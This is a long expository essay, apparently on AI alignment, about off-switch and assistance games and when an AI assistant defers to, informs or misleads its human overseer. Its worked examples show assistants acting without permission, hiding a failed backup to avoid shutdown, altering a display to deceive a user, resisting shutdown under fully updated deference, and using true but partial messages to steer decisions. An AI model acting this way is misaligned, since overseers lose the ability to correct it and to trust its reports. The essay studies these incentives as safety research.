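Their main example also involves deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that deletes the files, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

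| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A human with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 and −5, so she stops it. With version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 and +5, so she allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of rules does as well. The human is perfectly rational, but with legacy code she would decide wrongly every time, stopping it on version 1.0, where it works, and allowing it on 2.0, where it fails. For the assistant, waiting with legacy code is therefore worth −0.5 on average, while running it is worth 1. The human's ignorance has the same effect here as a high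 error rate had in the earlier calculation.

If the human can infer from her observation everything about the state that the assistant can infer from its own, then in some optimal policy pair the assistant always defers to her. If the assistant can infer everything she can, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues prove that, between these two cases, a better informed human does not always get more deference.

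The counterexample has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B. Type A has payoffs of +1 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and +3 on 2.0, while type B has payoffs of −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, she allows the code only on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A at once and wait only with type B. She then knows that any request concerns type B, so she allows it on 1.1 as well as 2.0, and the average rises to 4/3. Giving the human more information can therefore make the assistant wait less, and so can giving the assistant less information.

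The reason is that waiting has become a signal. If the assistant waits with only one type of code, the human can infer the type from the request. Under the original game's assumptions, *w*(*a*) informs the human about the proposed action. Here she can also learn something from it about the assistant's private knowledge, but only if some observations lead the assistant to act or switch itself off instead of waiting.

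Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown can be worrying even if it does so only when this raises the human's own expected payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, and maximising it then isn't always in their interest. The concern is reasonable, but the model can't be used to judge how serious it is, since it treats the payoff as correct by definition. They also leave open whether situations like their examples are common in practice.

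### Messages between the assistant and the human

If the assistant acts alone because the human lacks information, the obvious remedy is to let it give her that information. Garber and colleagues add a round of free messages, which both players send at the same time after making their observations. A larger set of possible messages never lowers the best expected payoff, because the players can always ignore the extra ones.

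With two messages available, the assistant in the file-deletion example can report whether its code is legacy or modern. The human then allows exactly the two combinations that work, and the average payoff rises from 1.75 to 2. The assistant could send the wrong message or ignore the distinction, but it does best by telling the human the truth, without being asked, and then waiting. Informing the human follows here from maximizing the payoff, but under fairly strong conditions. The players must share a payoff, sending the message must not reduce that payoff, and the human must know how to interpret the message.

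Complete communication doesn't guarantee deference. If the human tells the assistant her version number instead, the assistant can make every decision alone and also achieve a payoff of 2, so the payoff doesn't favour leaving the final decision to the human. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the assistant can report its whole observation, some optimal policy pair has it always waiting, and when the human can report hers, some optimal pair has it never waiting.

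A limited channel can even reduce deference. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant send more messages can make it wait strictly less often. An example adapted from their proof has three types of code, known to the assistant, and four types of machine, known to the human, with all twelve combinations equally likely. (With the payoffs in their proof, an assistant that always waits ties for best once it has two messages, so the table has −3 where theirs would have −4.)

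| Human's machine | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +20 | −40 | −3 |
| Machine 2 | −40 | +20 | −3 |
| Machine 3 | −40 | −40 | +4 |
| Machine 4 | +40 | +40 | +40 |

When the assistant can't send any information, it always waits. The human allows the code only on machine 4, where it always works, and the average payoff is 120/12 = 10. If the assistant has two messages, it uses them to tell her whether it has code 1 or code 2, because confusing those two reduces the payoff most. It runs code 3 without permission, and the average is 158/12, or about 13.2. If it waited with code 3 too, it would have to reuse one of the two messages, and the average would be slightly lower, at 157/12. With three messages it can identify every type of code, so it always waits again and the average is 164/12, or about 13.7.

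The assistant therefore defers fully when it can say nothing or everything, but bypasses the human when it can say only some things. A little more reporting does not always make an agent easier to stop. The drop in deference is mild in this example, since the loss from code 3 never exceeds 3, but the proof allows for games in which the assistant almost never waits once it has the extra message.

Garber and colleagues also prove that allowing the *human* fewer messages can make the assistant wait less. In their example, when the human can't send anything, the assistant waits in one situation and switches itself off in all the others. When she can send one of two messages, it waits more often, but it also sometimes acts without permission. The result is therefore less worrying than it sounds, because an assistant that waits less may be switching itself off instead.

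All of this assumes a human who understands the assistant's strategy. Garber and colleagues also consider one who judges an action only by her own observations and infers nothing from the assistant's decision to wait. In one example, an action has two possible payoffs in each of three situations: +1 and +1 in the first, +2 and −3 in the second, and −4 and −4 in the third. The human knows the situation, and the assistant knows which of the two payoffs applies. She allows the action only in the first situation, because its average payoff is negative in the other two, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she could tell only whether she was in the third situation, she would allow the action in both of the others. The assistant would switch itself off whenever the second payoff applied, and the expected payoff would rise to 1/2. Garber and colleagues note that an assistant could therefore have an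 incentive to leave such a human less informed. Withholding information for her own good would raise the payoff they share, but the assistant would not be informing her in Christiano's sense.

### Open questions, other facts and false proposals

The human in the off-switch game can only say yes or no to a plan the robot has already chosen. Suppose that if she still needs the folder, she wants the robot to move it to another disk, which is worth +5. A robot that asks what to do with the folder can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. One that only proposes to delete it can expect 9, because it can't learn from a refusal what she would have preferred. Waiting is a limited form of clarification, derived under the conditions above, and it helps only if the robot has thought of the right proposal.

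In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses between "play", which means acting autonomously, and "ask", which means deferring to human oversight. The system defers because of the rewards it has learned to expect, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants. The off-switch game is a special case in which oversight either permits the proposed action or shuts the system down. Despite the name "ask", neither model lets the system ask the human an open question.

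In the original game, the assistant has no way to mention the failed backup. The version with messages gives it one, but the payoff there depends only on whether the proposed action goes ahead. The assistant reports the type of code because this changes the human's decision about running it. The failed backup doesn't change the payoffs for deleting the folder, so reporting it would affect no decision, and the assistant would be indifferent to doing so. If the channel were limited, it would save its messages for facts about the folder. The assistant therefore has an incentive to report a fact only if it bears on the action under review, which may exclude an error it has already made.

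The game also has no false proposals, because its rules make the robot keep its promise. Otherwise, the robot could describe the folder as temporary files, so that the human always agreed to the deletion. This would be worth 5, the same as deleting the folder at once, because her decision would no longer depend on what the folder contained. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the bypassing moves as those that prevent the human from switching the robot off "by whatever means", which could arguably include such a lie. On that reading, the robot has no reason to lie while the human's error rate is below 0.31, and above that rate lying is worth as much as disabling the switch. The human would discover a disabled switch when she tried to use it, but after a false description she would believe she had made the decision herself.

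## Assistance games

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop an action that the robot has already chosen. In the general assistance game, both players have more moves to choose from and as many turns as they need. The robot can ask an open question, watch what the human does, or do the part of a job it is sure about.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the general game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what somebody wants from how they behave, and they identify two problems with using it to build helpful machines. First, a robot that copies the goals of the people it watches may try to get coffee for itself. They fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the standard methods assume the human acts as efficiently as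 she would alone. Somebody who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would rather explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button on the machine does.

### The rules of the game

At the start, chance fixes a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. She sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In every round after that:

- both players see the state of the world, and each chooses an action;
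- each sees what the other did;
- both receive the same reward, R, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ;
- the world moves to a new state.

The human and the robot do best by following an optimal policy pair, as in the off-switch game with private observations. Because they share the reward function R, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although R doesn't directly reward either activity.

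Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use paperclips and staples to illustrate how a human can teach a robot her preferences. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this for a strong preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, which is 0.04 less. But a robot that reads this as no strong preference makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

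The robot has to interpret the human's choice as she intended. An optimal policy pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, but real people and machines seldom have that chance. In his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) finds that when the human uses her actions purely as signals, the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes those signals differently from how she encoded them.

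### When the agent asks

The game needs no special machinery for questions. Asking is one of the robot's actions, answering is one of the human's, and R subtracts something for the time they take. The robot asks if the answer is worth more than that. Writing *a* for the action that follows, the answer is worth

E[max R(*a*; θ)] − max E[R(*a*; θ)]

In the first term, the robot learns θ and then picks the best action, and in the second, it picks the best action given its current beliefs.

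In the folder example, θ determines whether the human still needs the folder. If the probability that it is disposable is *p*, deleting it at once is worth 50*p* − 40, as before, and a robot that already knows the answer gets 10*p* on average. When *p* is 0.8 or more, deleting is the better guess, and the answer is worth 10*p* − (50*p* − 40) = 40 × (1 − *p*). Asking subtracts 1, so the robot asks when *p* is 0.9, because the answer is worth 4. When *p* is 0.98, the answer is worth only 0.8, so the robot deletes the folder without asking.

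The file-clearing example assumed that the overseer would answer truthfully. Here she has a reason to, because if she calls a needed folder disposable, the robot deletes it and she loses 40. The robot's question and her honest answer therefore both follow from the payoffs, provided that the two players understand each other's words and that *p* lies in the right range.

Because θ stays the same for the whole game, the robot can use one answer many times. Suppose it will find two folders of the same kind, each 98% likely to be disposable for the same reason. One answer is then worth 0.8 for each folder, or 1.6 in all, so the robot asks. This makes the robot more likely to ask questions at the start of a long job than on a single errand. The benefit depends on the human not changing her mind. If there is more than a 75% chance that her answer will no longer hold by the second folder, the answer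 is again worth less than 1.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games in which the human's preferences may differ from round to round. The assistant sees each round's reward but not what its other actions would have earned. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in adaptive settings.

The robot can also learn without asking. If it expects the human to sort through similar folders herself tomorrow, and waiting a day would subtract only 0.3, it will wait and watch. It will learn the same thing, but watching is not clarifying in the sense used here.

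### Which questions, and how early

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) compares assistance with ordinary reward learning. In reward learning, an agent first learns what the human wants and then acts, so it has to ask its questions before it knows which will matter. An assistant learns and acts in the same game, so it can choose when to ask.

Their examples are set in small simulated kitchens. In one, the robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know which filling the human wants, and she isn't available. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough and leaves the filling until she can tell it. In another, an apple may have worms in it, and the robot doesn't know how she would want to dispose of them, so it asks only if it finds some.

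The folder example shows why it is better to wait before asking. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that the robot will need the disk space. An answer now is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 that asking subtracts, so asking in advance loses 0.2. Waiting until space runs out and asking then is worth 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6. An optimal assistant therefore asks fewer questions than one that has to ask them all in advance, and it asks only about things that affect what it is about to do. These results describe optimal play in worlds small enough for a computer to search for the best policy, so they show what the objective favours rather than what a trained system will do. There is a little evidence about trained systems from Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), who trained neural networks on an assistance game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*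 (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) reports that the strategies those networks learned included seeking information and answering questions.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with how a robot can choose a question once it has decided to ask. In the paper, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, paying attention to the laptop on the table but not to how close the mug comes to people. An earlier method by the same researchers sorts the features of the task into those the demonstrations taught well, those they left unclear and those that don't matter. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it inferred about the second, and assumes that the third has almost no weight. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly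 all its remaining uncertainty concerns the unclear features, so the questions do too.

In simulation, this robot's choices scored 13.0% higher after five questions than those of a standard method that trusts the demonstrations on every feature. The lead was 11.3% after ten questions, and the largest lead in any set-up was 30.8%, after four questions. Merker and colleagues also tested the questions on 12 people, asking ten for each of two tasks. Targeted questions and short explanations naming the feature the robot was unsure about both helped it recover the right reward. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though people did not clearly prefer to have them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

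The problem that participant noticed also appeared in the simulations, where explanations helped at first but their benefit later declined when only one feature was unclear. The robot can't learn how to weigh the distance to people against the distance to the laptop from an answer that covers only the first. In the user study, Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of unclear features, so the results don't show how people fare with a robot that gets that list wrong.

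The robot in these experiments solves a narrower problem than the one in the assistance game. Its designers decide that it will ask ten questions, so its uncertainty about the reward affects only which questions it asks. It picks those that teach it most about the reward, without considering whether an answer would change what it does or whether to leave the person alone.

For a clarifying question to work, the human also has to know the answer. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps a human who doesn't yet know which of several options is best and learns by trying them. The robot could improve the results of most simulated learners if it had a correct model of how they learned. If it assumed that they already knew what they wanted and only made occasional mistakes, its help could leave them worse off than no help. In the file-clearing example, the robot would be making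 this error if it asked about a folder the human had forgotten and treated her guess as knowledge.

### A sign error

So far we have assumed that the robot is uncertain about θ but right about everything else, including what each value of θ would mean. Ryan Carey relaxed this assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

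In his example, the human recommends actions and the AI decides whether to follow them. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI believes that the first action is worth 2 + 52θ. The AI doesn't know that such errors are possible.

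A faulty AI takes the first action whatever the human recommends, because it expects that action to bring either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases. Each of these cases brings −50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No other case can bring more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative however well she plays.

Giving her an off switch makes no difference if the AI decides whether to obey it. The faulty AI may correctly infer from her order that θ is 1, which is what she was trying to tell it. But it then calculates that the action is worth 54, so it concludes that it should act rather than switch off.

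The same fault would stop the agent from asking about the folder. Suppose a sign error makes the agent count deleting a needed folder as +40. Deleting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13, and the agent would choose it whatever the human says. Because no answer can change what it does, the agent calculates that an answer has no value. An outside observer could not distinguish its silence from that of an agent with good reason to be sure.

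Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the AI does something else. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid the switch if it can still reach its goal that way. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down, so the human gets 0. A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but fails if it brings a small benefit, such as when the AI has another use for the switch's parts.

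Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper guarantees that a robot gains by waiting for a rational human, but it doesn't apply here because it requires correct beliefs about θ and what it means. Carey thinks such errors are realistic because nobody can reason over all possible worlds and values, so designers will use shortcuts, and the shortcuts will have bugs. His example uses invented numbers, so it can't show how common these bugs would be, but it does show that an off switch that works only when the rest of the system is right fails in the situation people want it for. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

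Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a less dramatic error with a similar result. If a robot's model of human preferences leaves out something that people care about, the robot will always have some chance of taking a worse action than the one they ordered. More observations don't remove the error, because none of the explanations the robot considers is right.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise a more general objection. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that an uncertain AI may have reason to let people shut it down, since they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but argues that the AI would do better to learn what they know and then pursue the goal without them.

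Suppose there are three equally likely theories of what people want, and pursuing the wrong one achieves nothing. The AI can achieve 100 by pursuing the right theory, while people acting alone would achieve 60. The AI could also avoid being shut down and study people until it knows which theory is right, which would reduce the result by 5.

| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Picks a theory and acts on it now | 33 |
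| Lets people shut it down and carry on by themselves | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which theory is right, then acts | 95 |

The AI defers if the third option isn't available, even though people are much less capable than it is. If the option is available, the AI resists shutdown from the beginning because it can foresee that it will learn what it needs, so the uncertainty that was supposed to make it defer only gives it a reason to collect information.

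This agent may be excellent at asking clarifying questions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what the colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The question was sincere and the AI used the answer well, but its designers had misspecified its goal.

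Making the AI permanently uncertain about its goal doesn't seem to help. If the AI thinks human behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer to humans. If it thinks some doubt will remain after it has seen all the evidence, it will average over the goals it still considers possible and act on that average, much as if it had a fixed goal. The rule the AI uses to turn evidence into a goal may also be wrong, and the AI has a reason to stop people from changing that rule.

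Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where much of the research on assistance games has taken place. In several replies to Astral Codex Ten, he argued that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could only happen if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours. An AI that starts from a weak prior, which rules out very little, will narrow down the possibilities gradually. In the meantime it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

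He also treated "keep observing" as an action like any other. He saw no problem with observing that is guaranteed to be harmless. But if it might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it. By the logic of the off-switch game, the AI should then announce its plan and give people the chance to stop it.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop learning before it is certain, once further information is worth less than what the AI would give up to get it. The folder supports this. At a probability of 0.98, the agent still has a doubt that the human could resolve, but it no longer asks. Russell argued that an AI in doubt will always prefer to announce its action. That is true when announcing and waiting don't make the result worse, as in the original off-switch game.

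Russell's last reply was that a small error in the AI's goal may not matter, because if people still get 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will probably be much better off than without its help. That is true, but the 99.9% describes the outcome, and a goal that looks nearly right on paper may lead to a worse one. Hadfield-Menell, whose thesis Russell co-supervised, gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete account of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses, which happens when the things left out compete for resources with the things included. He suggests limiting the system's impact or letting people keep revising its incentives, but an AI that has stopped deferring would have a reason to resist revision.

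Christiano drew a related conclusion in his 2017 post on corrigibility. He expects any agent's model of its overseer to be somewhat wrong. He argues that if the agent's way of inferring values differs even slightly from what the overseer would conclude on reflection, the agent and overseer become adversaries, just as they would if the agent's own long-term values were slightly wrong. This is part of his case for agents that follow the overseer's short-term preferences.

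His word "adversaries" is strong for a folder-clearing agent that misjudges a few files, because such an agent has little to gain by fighting. It fits better when the agent can succeed by itself and expects people to get in its way. Astral Codex Ten took the central disagreement to be whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it cannot correct. Carey's sign error and the incomplete models in Hadfield-Menell's thesis prove that it could. Neither shows how likely this is in a carefully built system, and nobody has yet built a system that would settle the question. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could train a deep learning system to hold the required uncertainty about human values. Russell accepted this doubt as fair for systems based on deep learning alone, but thought that future AI might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

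### Error messages and the failed backup

In the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, both players see the whole state of the world. The human would know about the failed backup as soon as the robot did, so the robot would have nothing to report. Emmons and colleagues let each player see only part of the state, in what they call a partially observable assistance game. In the closely related partially observable off-switch game, the assistant's main decision is whether to wait for the human.

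In their first example, an assistant installs software on a remote computer, and the installation works half the time. The computer keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which is encouraging because the log also exposes its failures.

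Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI systems on people's ratings. Lang and colleagues had shown that this method can reward a system for hiding error messages, because its output then looks better to the person rating it. An assistant in the game receives the same payoff as the human, regardless of how she would rate its work.

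The same distinction matters for the backup. Suppose that only the agent has noticed the failure, and that there is a 5% chance of the disk breaking before anyone next checks, which would lose the human 100. Reporting the failure subtracts 0.5, and the time she spends repairing it subtracts another 1. The expected value is therefore −5 for silence and −1.5 for reporting, so the agent reports. These figures are the same if the agent caused the failure, so it reports its own mistakes too, whereas an agent trained on ordinary ratings would keep quiet about them. In this example, the agent's reporting is derived from the human's payoffs.

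However, if the agent could repair the backup itself for 0.2, it would do so and say nothing, unless R gives some weight to the human's wish to know. The agent might also expect that reporting the failure would get it switched off. Suppose its remaining work is worth 8 and it thinks the human would wrongly stop it with probability *s* if it reported the failure. Reporting is then worth 8 × (1 − *s*) − 1.5, and silence is worth 8 − 5 = 3, so the agent hides the failure if *s* is above about 0.44. As in the off-switch game, an agent that underrates its overseer's judgment will act on that estimate.

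### When an optimal assistant hides something

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals perfectly would ever interfere with her observations. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have told her more. One observation tells her more than another if anyone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but not the reverse, as with a sharp photograph and a blurred copy.

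They found three reasons for the assistant to interfere. The first is that it knows something and has no other way to communicate it. A human asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. She will install one of them, which is worth 1 if it works with her other software and 0 if it doesn't. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. If two of the five available versions are compatible, she has a two-in-five chance of picking one of them from the full list, but is certain to do so if the assistant removes the other three. In every optimal policy pair for this game, the assistant removes entries.

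Whether she learns less from the shortened list than from the full one depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows its rule, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she could not do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the assistant's policy as a whole, and prove that there is always an optimal policy pair that avoids this kind of interference. They prefer "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world.

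That is reasonable inside the model, but users rarely know their software's policy. A user who didn't know it would conclude that the three missing versions didn't exist. She would install the right one this time, but might later tell a colleague that the others don't exist. The assistant isn't transparent under the definition used for the file-clearing example, because nothing on the screen gives her access to its reasons. Emmons and colleagues point out that commercial assistants already search the web and show users only a summary. They suggest that future systems could tell users about omissions and let users override them.

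A second reason is that people make mistakes, and may make more when they have more to read. In another example, a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when the options seem close in value. With the summary, she compares 0 with an average of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time. With the manual, she is almost always right when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1. Her choice is worth about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Hardly anyone would object to a summary, but the same reasoning would let an assistant with a low opinion of its user's judgment make most decisions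 for her.

In one simulation, a human chose among five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. She saw one quality of each product, while the assistant saw the other quality of some of them and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, the assistant did better to hide fewer, because hiding too many kept her from using what she knew. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid made the result worse.

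### Questions in disguise

The third reason for interference is to learn what the human wants. For example, a human has to choose one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. Both are built around ordinary processors (CPUs), one from AMD and the other from Intel, and she slightly prefers one brand. She has a much stronger preference between CPU machines and ones built around graphics processors (GPUs), but the assistant doesn't know which type she prefers. Later, the assistant will have to choose between the two types for her. It can learn her preference now by altering the display so that one of the two CPU machines appears to be a GPU machine, then seeing which she picks.

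Suppose the right brand today is worth 1 and the right type later is worth 10. If the assistant shows her the truth, she gets the right brand, but it later guesses the type correctly only half the time, for an expected total of 1 + 5 = 6. If it alters the display, she gets the right brand only half the time, but it always gets the type right later, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Asking her openly would secure both but subtract *c*, for a total of 11 − *c*. The assistant therefore asks openly when *c* is less than 0.5, and otherwise deceives her to learn the right type.

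Emmons and colleagues note that asking every time would be cumbersome for an assistant with many decisions to make, and that in some optimal policy pair the assistant doesn't mislead the human even without asking. The human could choose the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean the opposite, regardless of brand. No real user would do this without a prior agreement. If she just picks the machine she likes best, the assistant's best response is to mislead her.

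Emmons and colleagues prove that two of these three incentives disappear under certain conditions.

| Reason to interfere | What removes the need for it |
|---|---|
| The assistant has information to pass on | It has no private information, or it can send her unlimited free messages that she understands |
| The assistant wants to learn her preferences | Both can send each other unlimited free messages, or she plays her part in an optimal policy pair and the assistant has no private information |
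| She makes mistakes with fuller information | No general condition proved |

If the assistant is trying to learn the human's preferences, she must be able to send it messages as well as receive them. Emmons and colleagues also doubt that real communication is ever free of delay and error, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. A chat window makes interference less useful but doesn't rule it out.

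These calculations leave out the human's dislike of being misled. If altering the display took 5 off her reward, the trick would be worth 5.5 and telling the truth would be worth 6. Asking an open question would be the best choice as long as asking subtracted less than 5. The assistant would then be honest for the same reason that it is careful with her files. But it can account for her dislike of being misled only if its designers have included honesty among the preferences that θ can represent.

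## Models with an explicit ask action or a truthfulness term

An assistant in an assistance game is honest only when its payoffs make honesty worthwhile. Designers can avoid depending on this by writing the behaviour they want into the model, as two proposals from 2025 do. One gives the agent a separate utility for telling the truth, and the other gives it an action called "ask".

### Five utilities in order of priority

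*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from the off-switch game with private observations and adds messages from the assistant to the human. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five terms. The last column gives example weights.

| Term | What the assistant receives | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 7 |
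| Switch access | 0 if the switch stays as usable as before, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if certain other goals stay as achievable as before, down to −1 if not | 3 |
| Task reward | between −B and +B | 1 |

Nayebi calls the sum lexicographic, meaning that a higher term should always outweigh the terms below it, much as the first letter of a word matters most in a dictionary. A sum has this property only if the weights are far enough apart. Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights, Nayebi requires that

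α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|) × α₅

where *c* is the mildest penalty the low-impact term can give. The example weights meet these conditions if B is 1 and every low-impact penalty is the full −1. The file-clearing payoffs fit this range after division by 40, so deleting a disposable folder is worth +0.25 and deleting a needed one −1.

With these weights, a lie lowers the truthfulness term from +1 to −1, which subtracts 2 × 4 = 8 from the total. It could gain at most 3 from low impact and 2 from the task, so lying always lowers the total. Acting without approval does too, since it subtracts 14 and could gain at most 13.

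The assistant therefore always waits for the human, however often she makes mistakes. In the original off-switch game, the robot stopped waiting once the human's error rate passed 0.31. Nayebi's assistant would wait even for someone who decided by tossing a coin, because the deference term rewards waiting itself. This added term makes deference more dependable than in the original game and less sensitive to the quality of the human's decisions.

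### What counts as truthful

The messages are sentences in a finite formal language that describes the state of the world, S, and the assistant's own observation, O. The truthfulness term is

U₃ = +1, if every message the assistant sends is true of S and O

U₃ = −1, otherwise

An assistant that sends nothing receives +1, because there is no message that could be false. Nayebi's proof relies on this to show that an assistant can improve any policy that includes lies by replacing each false sentence with a true one "or the empty string".

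The term also depends on whether a sentence is true, not on whether the assistant believes it. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the backup has failed. If it sends "the backup has failed", its expected score from the truthfulness term is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, whereas silence always scores 1. After weighting, the difference is 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 it could get by deleting a disposable folder. So the term, which is meant to encourage honesty, discourages the assistant from giving warnings it is unsure about. The assistant can avoid the penalty by describing only what it saw, such as the backup program returning an error, but the term gives it no reason to do so.

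This model has no questions, because its language contains only sentences that are true or false. The human can reply only by allowing or stopping the proposed action. In the one-round game, the assistant also can't describe its reasons, because its sentences cover only the world and its observation. Like the original off-switch game, the model assumes transparency about the plan, and the new term adds truthfulness about facts.

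### The backup and the half-truth

Suppose the assistant now knows for certain that the backup has failed, and it is about to ask for permission to delete the folder. It could add any of these messages:

| Message | Truthfulness term |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 |
| "The backup has failed" | +1 |
| "The folder takes up three gigabytes" | +1 |
| "All backups are up to date" | −1 |

The term rules out the last message and treats the other three alike. The choice between them falls to the two lower terms.

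The low-impact term compares what the assistant expects to happen after its move with a baseline. In the version Nayebi revised for a January 2026 workshop, the baseline is what would happen if the assistant did nothing at that step. Saying nothing about a backup that has already failed matches the baseline exactly, so it incurs no penalty, but a warning might. Nayebi suggests that the term could track, among other things, whether somebody can still switch the assistant off. The formula for this depends only on whether a shutdown remains possible, which a warning doesn't affect. But Nayebi explains it as penalising any change the assistant causes in the *probability* that someone presses the off switch. On that reading, a warning that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would incur a penalty.

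As in the off-switch game with messages, the task reward doesn't favour the warning either, because the backup is irrelevant to the deletion. If the news might lead the human to stop everything, the assistant does better by keeping quiet. Informing is therefore absent in this case. It would be derived if the fact helped her decide about the folder, but only to the extent that the task reward is correct.

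That condition is serious because people want to be able to correct an agent in case its task reward is wrong. Suppose the reward counts only the disk space freed, and deleting any folder earns +0.25. The human has forgotten what is in the folder. The assistant knows that nobody has edited it for a year and that another program reads it every night. If the assistant mentions only the first fact, she will agree to the deletion. If it mentions both, she will refuse. Both messages are true, and each earns +1. In Nayebi's proof, the assistant settles such ties by sending the true message with the highest expected task reward, given how the human will respond, so it leaves out the second fact.

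Nayebi acknowledges in the first version that a truthful message "can omit crucial information", and uses the low-impact term to restrain the assistant's actions. According to the revised version, this term blocks statements that are true but mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. That could work for the folder if the term tracks whether anyone can recover the files, because a permanent deletion would then subtract 3, far more than the 0.25 it earns.

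But the penalty is for losing the folder, not for the half-truth. A full and honest account that led the human to approve deleting a disposable folder would incur the same penalty. Unless the term also penalised her refusal, the assistant would do best to choose true statements that made her refuse. And if she could recover deleted files from a recycle bin, the half-truth would incur no penalty. The low-impact term can prevent some of the harm that misleading omissions cause, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to be informative.

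### What the proofs guarantee

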